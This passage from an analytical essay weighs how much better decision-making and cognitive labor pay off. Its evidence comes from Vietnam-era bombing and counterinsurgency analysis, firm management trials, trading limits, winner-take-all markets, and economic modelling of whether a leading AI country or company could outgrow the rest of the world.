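Air planners used the grades, along with other information, to decide where to bomb. Dell and Querubin realised that the rounding had created something close to an experiment, because they could compare hamlets just below a cutoff with hamlets just above it. To recalculate the unrounded scores, they recovered the survey answers from computer tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit against IBM, and found the probability tables in uncataloged papers.

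The two groups had been similar before they received their grades. For the rest of the American war, the share of months in which aircraft or artillery struck nearby was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff. The average share was 26 percent. The grades had no such effect in 1969, when the computer calculated them but nobody sent them to planners. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grades directly affected where ground troops went, so they attribute the later differences between the hamlets mainly to bombing.

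The table shows their estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
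| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

Bombing therefore strengthened the people it was meant to defeat. The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village, so the increase did not come only from Viet Cong units moving in from elsewhere. Neighboring areas did not become safer either. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing drove villagers into cities, where the government could control them, as some American strategists had hoped.

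The grades also created a vicious circle in which bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. Planners who trusted the system would have seen the lower grade as a reason to bomb again.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Hamlets just below a cutoff were only about 4.5 percentage points more likely to have a guerrilla squad, and Dell and Querubin scale this up about sixfold to estimate the effect of average bombing. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 5 to 49 percentage points. The results apply only to places that planners bombed because of a low grade. Strikes based on good intelligence about an important target may have worked better.

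Nobody made this comparison during the war, although the government had the data and two psychologists had published the basic method in 1960. With more analysts, the government might well have thought of it and gained useful knowledge without any new equipment.

### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compare two ways of fighting the insurgency. The Army relied on firepower and large operations to find and destroy the enemy. The Marines did more to place small units in villages, work with local forces, and build schools and clinics. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the one next to it. Dell and Querubin therefore looked at 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary.

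On the Marines' side, armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present, and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less common. These gaps are surprisingly large, given that the average rates of armed presence and attacks were only about a third, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Health care and education were also better on the Marines' side, but the Viet Cong's political organisation was equally active on both sides.

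Villagers in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. This comparison is weaker because it covers hamlets up to 100 kilometers from the boundary and the surveys started only in March 1970, the month the Army took command of the Marines' region.

The two forces may have differed in other ways, but their recruits had similar scores on the military's aptitude test, and the Viet Cong had made similar numbers of attacks on each side of the boundary before the Marines arrived. The results suggest that a different plan could have achieved more with similar soldiers, though they don't show that it would have won the war.

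### Why the analysis did not help more

Daddis, an Army officer, rejects the common claim that the Army cared only about body counts. Westmoreland's headquarters also reported on roads, hamlet defenses, air strikes and weapons losses, among other things. Daddis thinks it collected too much data and did too little analysis. Few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency, and the command never settled whether its main task was to destroy North Vietnamese units or protect villages. A measure that suited one task could be useless for the other. In *No Sure Victory*, a review of Daddis's published book, Crane (2012) agrees that the Army mistook effort for progress. Crane adds that the team writing a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006 found that choosing measures was its hardest task.

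False data were only part of the problem. One former adviser wrote that his colleagues inflated hamlet grades to show progress. Yet grades tended to fall in the years Dell and Querubin studied, and separate opinion surveys supported their main results. The hamlet data were good enough to show that the bombing was backfiring.

Another explanation is that the United States could not have achieved its goal through analysis, however good. Many Vietnamese saw the government in Saigon as the successor to French colonial rule, and communist leaders were prepared to accept enormous losses to defeat it. In terms of contest theory, those leaders valued the prize far more than the Americans did. Better targeting could reduce the harm the Americans did but not make the Saigon government legitimate. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the United States never tried the Marines' approach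 across the whole country.

Enthoven and Smith offer a fourth explanation, that hardly anyone applied systems analysis to how the United States fought. Washington set troop levels and restricted some bombing, but commanders in Vietnam decided how to use their forces, and no one in Washington regularly checked whether their operations worked. Enthoven and Smith were defending their own office, but the records partly support them. The 1966 entries in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a* show Enthoven dealing with deployment plans and bookkeeping, and his office didn't begin regular reports on the war until 1967.

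Their defense is weaker as an account of McNamara's management as a whole. According to Daddis, Westmoreland's staff followed McNamara's advice to measure everything they could, which helped overwhelm them with data. But the defense does explain why Enthoven's evidence on who started the fighting had so little effect. Enthoven was telling generals who did not answer to him that their whole strategy was wrong, whereas Coastal Command's scientists in the Second World War advised commanders who agreed that the goal was to sink U-boats and who could change a depth setting themselves.

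A hundred times as many analysts might have found the harm from bombing earlier, but Johnson and Westmoreland would still have had to believe them. Clever advisers could also give bad advice. Two of the strongest advocates of bombing were the political scientist McGeorge Bundy and the economist Walt Rostow, who reasoned from general theories of deterrence and development and knew little about Vietnam.

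The analysis helped persuade McNamara, who by 1966 was urging Johnson to look for a way out of the war. But he kept his doubts private, lost influence and left office in early 1968. The Defense Department has estimated that the war cost American taxpayers more than $1 trillion. If Johnson had accepted the unfavorable evidence in 1966, the United States could have avoided much of that cost and most of its deaths in the war, even though no analyst had found a way to win.

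## Management quality and the gaps between firms

The value of good decisions is easier to measure in firms than in war. Thousands of plants make the same product with similar machines and workers, and an owner who gets good advice can act on it, whereas McNamara's analysts had one war to study and the generals could ignore them. Economists have compared such plants for decades, and in a few cases they have given advice to some firms and withheld it from others.

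### Plants with the same inputs

Economists usually compare plants by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of machines, labor and materials. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. In an industry where the gap is one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio is about 2.3.

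Syverson contrasts this with Hsieh and Klenow's 2009 study of China and India, where the ratios were about five to one. Different methods explain part of the contrast, because Hsieh and Klenow calculated an American ratio of 3.3. They blamed such gaps mainly on capital and workers being stuck in the wrong plants, rather than on bad managers.

Productivity measured this way is a residual, so it includes everything that raises output but is not counted as an input. Better-trained workers, newer machines with the same book value and luck all make a plant look well run. Prices also distort the measure, since most records show revenue rather than physical output, and a plant with no local competitors can charge more without being more efficient. But efficient plants tend to charge less, which makes their advantage look smaller in revenue data, and studies that count physical units find even larger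 gaps.

Some of the measured dispersion comes from errors in the data. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared American factories' raw census responses with the edited data that economists normally use, and found far more dispersion in the raw data. On one measure of how well industries distribute their inputs among plants, the edited data scored about five times as high as the raw data in 2002 and 2007, and 50 times as high in 2012. Editing removes mistakes, but it can also remove real differences, and countries that edit their data differently are hard to compare.

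The persistence of the gaps is better evidence that they are real. Plants keep about 60 to 80 percent of their lead or lag from one year to the next, which random errors could not produce. If that rate held, 8 to 33 percent of a lead would remain after five years. The true fade is probably slower, because errors in each year's figures make productivity look less stable than it is.

### How much management explains

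To find out how much of the gap between firms comes from management, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone plant managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm set targets and whom it promoted, and scored the answers without telling the managers they were being scored. When two interviewers scored the same firm separately, their scores correlated at 0.73.

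Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity. Syverson calculates that this is 10 to 23 percent of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity. The survey covered daily operations, not strategic decisions such as which products to make. Scores were higher where competition was stronger and lower where the founder's eldest son had inherited the top job.

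Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and Van Reenen later used many more interviews to estimate that management accounts for about 30 percent of the productivity differences between countries. That figure depends on how much output rises when management improves, which can't be determined from surveys alone because a successful firm may be able to afford better managers.

### The Indian textile trial

An experiment in India avoided this problem by assigning help at random. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which began in 2008 and involved 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned weaving firms near Mumbai. The firms averaged about 270 employees. Most of their plants recorded quality defects, but fewer than a third reviewed the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way to act on them.

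Consultants spent a month studying each plant in the experiment and then recommended changes from a list of 38 standard practices. In the treatment plants, they stayed another four months to help managers make these changes. The control plants got only light advice later. The share of the listed practices in use rose by an average of 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and 12 points in the control plants.

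Output rose 9.4 percent relative to the control plants, and total factor productivity about 17 percent in the first year. The plants scrapped less cloth, kept less yarn in stock and had fewer loom breakdowns. Bloom and colleagues estimate that profits rose about $325,000 a year per plant. They put the one-year return at 130 percent of what the consulting would have cost, which implies a price of about $250,000.

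The control plants also received a diagnosis and a list of recommendations, so the 17 percent is the additional gain from help with carrying out the advice. That help was still cognitive labor, since the consultants brought no new looms. But they spent much of their time winning the confidence of skeptical directors, often by first trying an easy change in one part of the factory. A side with a million AI consultants could write all the reports in a day, but it might still have to wait for the directors to trust the advice.

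The trial was small, and the estimated gain changed between versions of the main paper on the experiment. A 2011 draft of that paper, *Does Management Matter?*, put the gain at 11 percent.

When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had lost 40 percent of the improvement in their management scores. The control plants had lost two thirds of their smaller improvement, so the gap was still about 20 percentage points. Bloom and colleagues estimated that output per worker was 35 percent higher in the treated firms, but they inferred this from looms per worker and had no money to measure total factor productivity again. Plants dropped practices most often when a new manager arrived or the directors were busy.

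### Training in Italy and wartime America

After the Second World War, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American firms and gave other Italian firms subsidized loans for advanced machines (Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*). An unexpected budget cut then excluded some firms that had applied. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli 2019) compares these firms with the ones that took part. Firms that sent managers to America kept improving relative to the excluded firms for at least 15 years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. Each program also increased the gains from the other.

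The American government had run a similar program at home between 1940 and 1945, Training Within Industry, for firms involved in war production. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, followed all 11,575 firms that applied. Training raised sales by 5.3 percent in the first year, 21.7 percent after eight years and 16 percent after ten. A later comment with the same title reproduced these main findings.

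Sales are a weaker measure than productivity, because a trained firm can win customers from an untrained one without the country producing any more. However, firms in the trained firms' supply chains also gained, so the program did more than shift sales between firms. The slow growth of the effect also matters for judging AI, because a measurement taken a year after this training would have found only a quarter of the peak effect.

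### Ability and pay

Comparing individuals is another way to estimate the value of better thinking. *Returns to Skills Around the World* (Hanushek et al., 2015) found that, on average across 23 countries, workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned about 18 percent more. At that rate, someone two standard deviations above the mean earns about twice as much as someone two below it.

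Researchers disagree about whether the return flattens at the top. Kording and Marinescu think it does, and cite a 2023 study by Keuschnigg and colleagues of about 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance test. Average scores rose with earnings for most of the range, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and fell slightly among the highest earners. Kording and Marinescu also mention Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140, most of whom had good but not extraordinary careers. Terman's team had rejected two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low.

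Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) examined about 48,000 people from four British and American studies and found no threshold above which higher ability stopped helping. Other research followed children who scored in the top 1 percent in mathematics at about age 13. Those near the top of that group later earned more doctorates and patents than those near the bottom.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at the average ability of people at each level of pay, while Brown and colleagues looked at how people at each level of ability fared. Suppose higher ability always raises pay a little, but a few people also inherit a company or happen to join one just before it takes off. They will be a large share of the highest earners and will pull down that group's average score, even though higher ability still raises pay. The Swedish figures are therefore good evidence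 that ability is not what separates the highest-paid 1 percent from the people just below them, but they do little to show that more ability would not raise pay.

Pay is also an imperfect measure of the value of what thinking produces. An inventor may earn only a tiny part of what an invention is worth to others, and a clever trader may earn a great deal mostly at the expense of other traders.

### AI advice to entrepreneurs

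A cheap AI adviser could reach millions of small businesses, but it may not bring them gains like the 17 percent that good advice brought to a weaving plant. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the others received an ordinary business guide. On average, the assistant made no difference to revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained about 15 to 20 percent, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8 to 10 percent.

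The reason is less clear. The weaker owners may have brought harder problems, or they may have been worse at choosing which suggestions to follow. A chatbot might suggest that a struggling shopkeeper cut prices or advertise more, but it has never seen her shop and may not be able to help her choose between them. The Indian consultants, by contrast, spent months inside the plants.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a more even result from an experiment at Procter & Gamble, in which 776 employees developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and AI helped employees with little experience of product development to catch up. But judges scored the ideas on paper, and developing an idea that scores well is much easier than making a business profitable. Both experiments also used models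 far behind today's, so they are better evidence about how people use advice than about how good AI advice can be.

### Why the best-run firms do not take over

A plant can survive even when another makes nearly twice as much from the same inputs. Syverson's explanation is that every firm has a best size, beyond which an extra unit costs more to make than it brings in. Its costs rise as it expands, or it has to cut prices to attract customers who prefer another product or live far away. Higher productivity increases the best size but doesn't remove the limit.

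A simple model shows how far an efficient firm would expand. Suppose two firms pay the same for inputs and add the same percentage to their costs. Call ε the percentage by which one firm's sales rise relative to the other's when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If the firms' productivities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm's share of revenue is

A₁^(ε−1) / (A₁^(ε−1) + A₂^(ε−1)).

This is the ratio form of the contest success function, with m equal to ε − 1. Estimates of ε for competing manufactured goods usually lie between 3 and 10. When ε is 3, a firm 17 percent more productive than its rival gets 58 percent of the market, and one 92 percent more productive gets 79 percent. When ε is 10, the shares are 80 and 99.7 percent. We would therefore expect rivals to keep part of the market where products differ, and a well-run firm to take nearly all of it where customers see little difference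 between products and the firm can grow freely.

Firms can seldom grow freely. The directors of the Indian firms all belonged to the owning families, and *Does Management Matter?* concludes that limits on managers' time kept good firms from expanding enough to drive out bad ones. The treated firms did open more plants, but they took three years to do it. One firm in the study was closing in 2017 because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over. More planners would relieve the shortage of directors' time if the families trusted outside people or machines to run a plant. A larger firm would still need more looms, buildings, loans and buyers.

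Hsieh and Klenow estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India if capital and workers moved between plants as freely as in the United States. Many of the barriers to such moves are political, such as cheap credit for state-owned firms, and better planning would do little to remove them.

Rivals can copy a well-run firm, but they are slow to do so. In the Indian study, *Does Management Matter?*, the new practices had been standard in America, Europe and Japan for decades. They spread to other plants in the same firm but hardly at all to other firms. According to the study, owners had not adopted them earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of a practice, and others did not believe it would be profitable. This slow spread makes a management lead more durable than a tactic that an enemy can see and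 imitate.

### What better management could add to a country

If a country used its extra planners to bring every plant up to the 90th percentile of its industry, a plant in the middle would make almost 40 percent more from the same inputs, given a ratio of 1.92 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If management accounts for only 10 to 23 percent of the gap, as the interviews suggest, the gain would be 3 to 8 percent. The gain in the Indian trial falls between these estimates, but its plants started far behind the best practice. In a contest with m at 3, a country that became 40 percent stronger would beat a previously equal rival 73 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for one that became 8 percent stronger.

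Gains from running existing plants better are therefore in the tens of percent, or perhaps a factor of two where management is very bad. This evidence doesn't suggest that a hundredfold gain is possible. But it compares human-run firms only with each other, and firms in the trials learned existing methods. Inventing a better way to weave cloth, or something to replace cloth, would be research, where the possible gains are larger and the experiments take longer.

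## When a lead stops paying and when it grows: trading profits and winner-take-all markets

A firm with better managers still needs looms, buildings and buyers before it can grow, but a trading firm that predicts prices better than its rivals needs little except money and can act within seconds. If superior thinking alone could take over an economy, we would expect the best traders to come closest. They become extremely rich, but their own trades limit what they can earn from each prediction. In some other markets, success makes further success easier, so a small lead can grow until rivals have little left. Economists call this increasing returns.

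### How buying uses up a forecast

A trader who expects a share to rise pushes up its price as she buys, so she pays more for the last shares than for the first. Traders therefore split large orders into many small ones. Even so, *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) describes this price impact as the main cost of trading for firms that manage a lot of money.

Price impact grows roughly with the square root of an order's size, so an order twice as large moves the price only about 1.4 times as far. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls this arguably one of the most robust regularities that researchers have found in 30 years. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier studies, in which the exponent is typically about 0.5.

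If the cost per dollar grows with the square root of the position, Q, the total cost is cQ^1.5, where c is higher in markets that absorb orders less easily. Let α (alpha) be the trader's edge, the percentage by which she correctly expects the price to rise. Her profit is

αQ − cQ^1.5.

Profit is highest when α = 1.5c√Q, which gives a best position of 4α²/(9c²) and a profit of 4α³/(27c²). Price impact then uses up two thirds of the edge. In the table's example, buying $100 million of a stock costs 0.2 percent in price impact.

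| Edge | Position | Impact cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $25 million | 0.10% | $50,000 |
| 0.3% | $100 million | 0.20% | $100,000 |
| 0.3% | $200 million | 0.28% | $34,000 |
| 0.3% | $225 million | 0.30% | 0 |
| 0.6% | $400 million | 0.40% | $800,000 |

With an edge of 0.3 percent, the trader's capacity limit is $100 million, so another billion dollars would add nothing to her profit from this trade. But doubling her edge would multiply the profit by eight, because she could earn twice as much per dollar on four times as many dollars.

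This large return to better forecasts has limits. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that the impact of small orders is closer to linear, and with linear impact, doubling the edge multiplies the profit by only four. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the square-root law holds only for orders that are a small part of total trading, so it may not apply to a firm that tries to buy much of a market at once. The edge also can't exceed the actual mispricing, so once a trader has predicted all of it, further thought about the same share earns nothing more.

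Cleverly disguising a large order may not help much either. *The "double" square-root law* describes a test on Tokyo Stock Exchange data in which researchers randomly shuffled traders' identities to create artificial large orders. These had the same price impact as real ones, which suggests that prices respond to the trading itself rather than to what a particular buyer knows.

A firm with more analysts can look for more mispriced shares, but its rivals are looking too. Suppose ten firms find the same 0.3 percent edge and each buys the amount that maximizes its own profit, given what the others buy. Together they buy about twice as much as one firm would have bought alone, which moves the price closer to its correct level. Their combined profit is about $29,000, or $2,900 each, whereas one firm alone would have earned $100,000.

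### Funds that turn money away

Few investment funds beat the market year after year, even though some of their managers may be skilled. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, explains this with a model in which some managers are skilled but all find it harder to beat the market with more money. Investors put money into successful funds until they expect no more, after fees, than they would get from the market as a whole. Skilled managers end up running larger funds and earn more in fees, while their investors get ordinary returns. A fund's percentage return is therefore a poor measure of its manager's skill.

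Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, avoided this by closing its Medallion fund to new outside investors in 1993 and buying out the remaining outsiders by about 2005. Renaissance does not publish Medallion's results, but Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits.

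Renaissance kept its Medallion fund to about $10 billion in later years by paying out the profits. If the fund could have reinvested all its profits at 66 percent a year, $10 billion would have grown to about $1.6 trillion in ten years and $250 trillion in twenty, more than the value of all the world's listed shares.

In 2005 Renaissance opened a different fund to outsiders. It held shares for longer than Medallion did so that it could invest far more money. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 percent while the outsiders' fund lost about 20 percent. One year is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that even a firm with exceptional researchers could not apply its best methods to a much larger sum.

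### Races between fast traders

When news makes a quoted price out of date, fast traders race to buy or sell at that price before the firm offering it can cancel. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used London Stock Exchange records from 2015 that included failed attempts to trade, so they could identify the losers as well as the winners.

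Trading firms raced over each large company's shares about once a minute, and a typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and his colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

These contests are extremely decisive, since a trader who is a millionth of a second faster can take the whole prize. But a firm that won every race would earn only about $5 billion a year from them. If all the firms became twice as fast, they would compete for about the same money with more expensive equipment.

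### Trading revenue and national budgets

The total revenue of trading firms roughly indicates how much money superior trading can earn. Jane Street, the most successful of them, earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025 with 3,500 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That is about $11 million per employee. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) puts the combined revenue of all trading firms other than banks at $114 billion, 45 percent more than in 2024.

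The firms' $114 billion in revenue could pay for a substantial military, since Britain spends roughly $80 billion a year on its armed forces. But it would have covered about six days of US federal spending, which was about $7 trillion in the 2025 financial year. The firms also have to pay their staff and other costs out of this revenue. Some of it pays them for always being ready to buy and sell, which is a service to other investors rather than a reward for forecasting.

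Forecasts that take longer to come true leave room for larger bets, because a trader can build up a position over months. But she may run out of money before she is proved right. Fortune (2026) reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, faced margin calls (demands from lenders for more collateral) in July 2026 and sold much of its holdings of listed shares to Citadel. Sen (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* that Jane Street, which had a stake in the fund, took a $15 billion hit that month. Jane Street had still made more than $40 billion in trading revenue since the start of the year.

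Jane Street had also invested early in Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and its 2025 revenue includes gains on such investments. When one use of an insight reaches its capacity limit, the owner can invest the profits in another business that has room for more capital.

### Superstars and lock-in

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals. Suppose a million people each want one recording of a sonata, and two pianists have recorded it at the same price. If one pianist is slightly better and 90 percent of buyers choose her recording for that reason, she sells 900,000 copies and her rival sells 100,000. This can happen because hearing the worse recording twice does not make up for missing the better one, and because the better pianist can serve another listener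 at almost no cost. If both could only give concerts, the better one would soon run out of seats and many listeners would have to hear her rival.

An AI model is partly like a recording, because its owner can sell the same model to every customer. But answering each question takes chips, so a company with the best model but too few chips has to leave some customers to its rivals.

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied similar reasoning to chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). They calculated that a large American firm's value would rise by only 0.016 percent if it replaced the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented, who earns about six times as much. For a firm worth $100 billion, that increase is $16 million, so the largest firms have good reason to bid for the best candidate.

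Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay and firm size, so their figure would be wrong if boards often pay for luck or connections. Their reasoning also applies to countries. Planning that makes a military 1 percent more effective is worth ten times as much to a country with ten times as many ships and soldiers.

A lead can also grow because customers prefer what other people already use. W. Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Buyers arrive in random order, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, every later buyer chooses A, including those who would otherwise prefer B.

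One of the two technologies eventually wins the whole market, although neither is better. If they start level, each has an even chance, but a technology that gets ten users ahead by luck wins 74 percent of the time.

A worse technology can win if it gets an early lead, though economists disagree about how often this happens. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat a faster layout designed by August Dvorak. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak, and that Dvorak had been involved in producing some of it.

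### Luck in a music market

Luck is hard to separate from quality in a real market, because we see each product succeed or fail only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts got round this by creating several copies of the same market. They let about 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided into eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

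Showing people the download counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. One song ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. But a song that independent listeners ranked in the top five had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five in a given world.

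In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. Many songs kept their false popularity, but the best ones gradually recovered.

A company or country that dominates a market with increasing returns may therefore owe much of its lead to early luck, so we can't infer from the size of the lead how much better its thinking was. But these songs were free, and a bad choice wasted a few minutes of the listener's time. A company choosing an AI system for important work has more reason to test it than to copy other buyers.

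### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It would produce half of the world's output in less than five years, 90 percent in 14 years and 99 percent in about 25. If it grew by 3 percent and the rest of the world by 2 percent, it would need more than a century to reach half. A temporary burst of growth would therefore change the country's share little unless the gap in growth rates were very large.

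Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how such a gap might persist and even widen. Once AI and robots can do all the work, including building more robots, a country grows faster as its economy gets bigger. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy that starts at Y₀ reaches

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

after t years, where k sets the speed. The table starts with two economies of 60 and 40 units, which initially grow at 3 and 2 percent a year.

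| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output a few months after year 33, so it must fail before then. Forethought points out that the leader could pull this far ahead only if its output eventually doubled every couple of years or faster. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

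The example also assumes that the two economies do not trade. If they do, the outcome depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

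No country makes everything it needs, so a country that left world trade would lose output. Forethought imagines that a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would recover quickly. It could also threaten to leave to get better terms of trade, or reduce its trade gradually.

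Forethought finds it much harder to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or steal it. Selling AI abroad would also help to spread new machines. If American AI systems showed German workers how to build better robots in German factories, those robots would be in Germany, and the next generation they built might be too. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Spying might become harder if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know anything worth stealing.

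Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. A group that had seized power or an alliance that wanted to exclude authoritarian countries might make that effort. The alliance's members might hesitate, though, because any majority of them could later exclude the others in the same way.

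A single company would find this harder. Productive capital outside the company is worth about $400 trillion. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories and had nine months before rivals caught up with its AI, that capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's. Forethought originally expected it to double about once a year, and at that rate overtaking would take nearly nine years. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved its own software.

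Forethought deliberately leaves out war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI might attack the rival's data centers or chip plants before that happened. They also think only a sudden leap in AI would bring such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. In the table, though, the larger economy's share rises by only 9 percentage points in the first 20 years and by 29 in the next 13. A rival might see little reason to act until the gap was growing too fast to close.

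### How long a lead in AI lasts

So far, AI developers have not pulled away from their rivals this way. Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

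These figures understate how long a company can stay ahead, because a company sometimes overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, o1, for another 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months. Some of the other lead changes were also too small to be statistically significant.

Followers in AI have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or six months on a stricter test. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The order between countries has been more stable. According to Epoch AI, every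 leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

A steady lag means that followers improve about as fast as the leader without catching up. The same lag matters more when growth is faster. If a country's industry doubles every year, a four-month lead makes it 26 percent larger than an equally fast follower's. If industry doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as large. Rapid imitation is therefore much less reassuring if growth is as fast as the most optimistic writers expect.

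### Imitation, market size and reinvestment

The growth of a lead depends first on whether reinvestment adds to it faster than imitation reduces it. Suppose a company is 20 percent ahead of its rival. Each year it reinvests its profits and widens the lead by a quarter, and then the rival copies enough to close a third of the gap. After ten years the lead is about 3 percent. If the rival closes only a tenth of the gap each year, the lead grows to about 65 percent over the same period.

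The size of the market limits how long a lead can keep growing. Rivals never managed to copy Renaissance's Medallion fund, but Renaissance could not reinvest the fund's profits in the same trades. An AI company has more room to grow because cognitive labor makes up about a third of the American economy by the estimate used earlier, or roughly $10 trillion a year. That is nearly 90 times the 2025 revenue of all non-bank trading firms. The company can also spend its revenue on chips to serve more customers and train better models, as long as it can get enough chips and electricity.

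Imitation is the larger obstacle for such a company, and selling access to its models makes imitation easier. Forethought notes that rivals can train their models on the output of any AI system they can buy access to, and that OpenAI made systems similar to o1 much easier to build just by announcing it. A company that kept its best model secret would be harder to copy, but it would give up revenue that it could have spent on chips.
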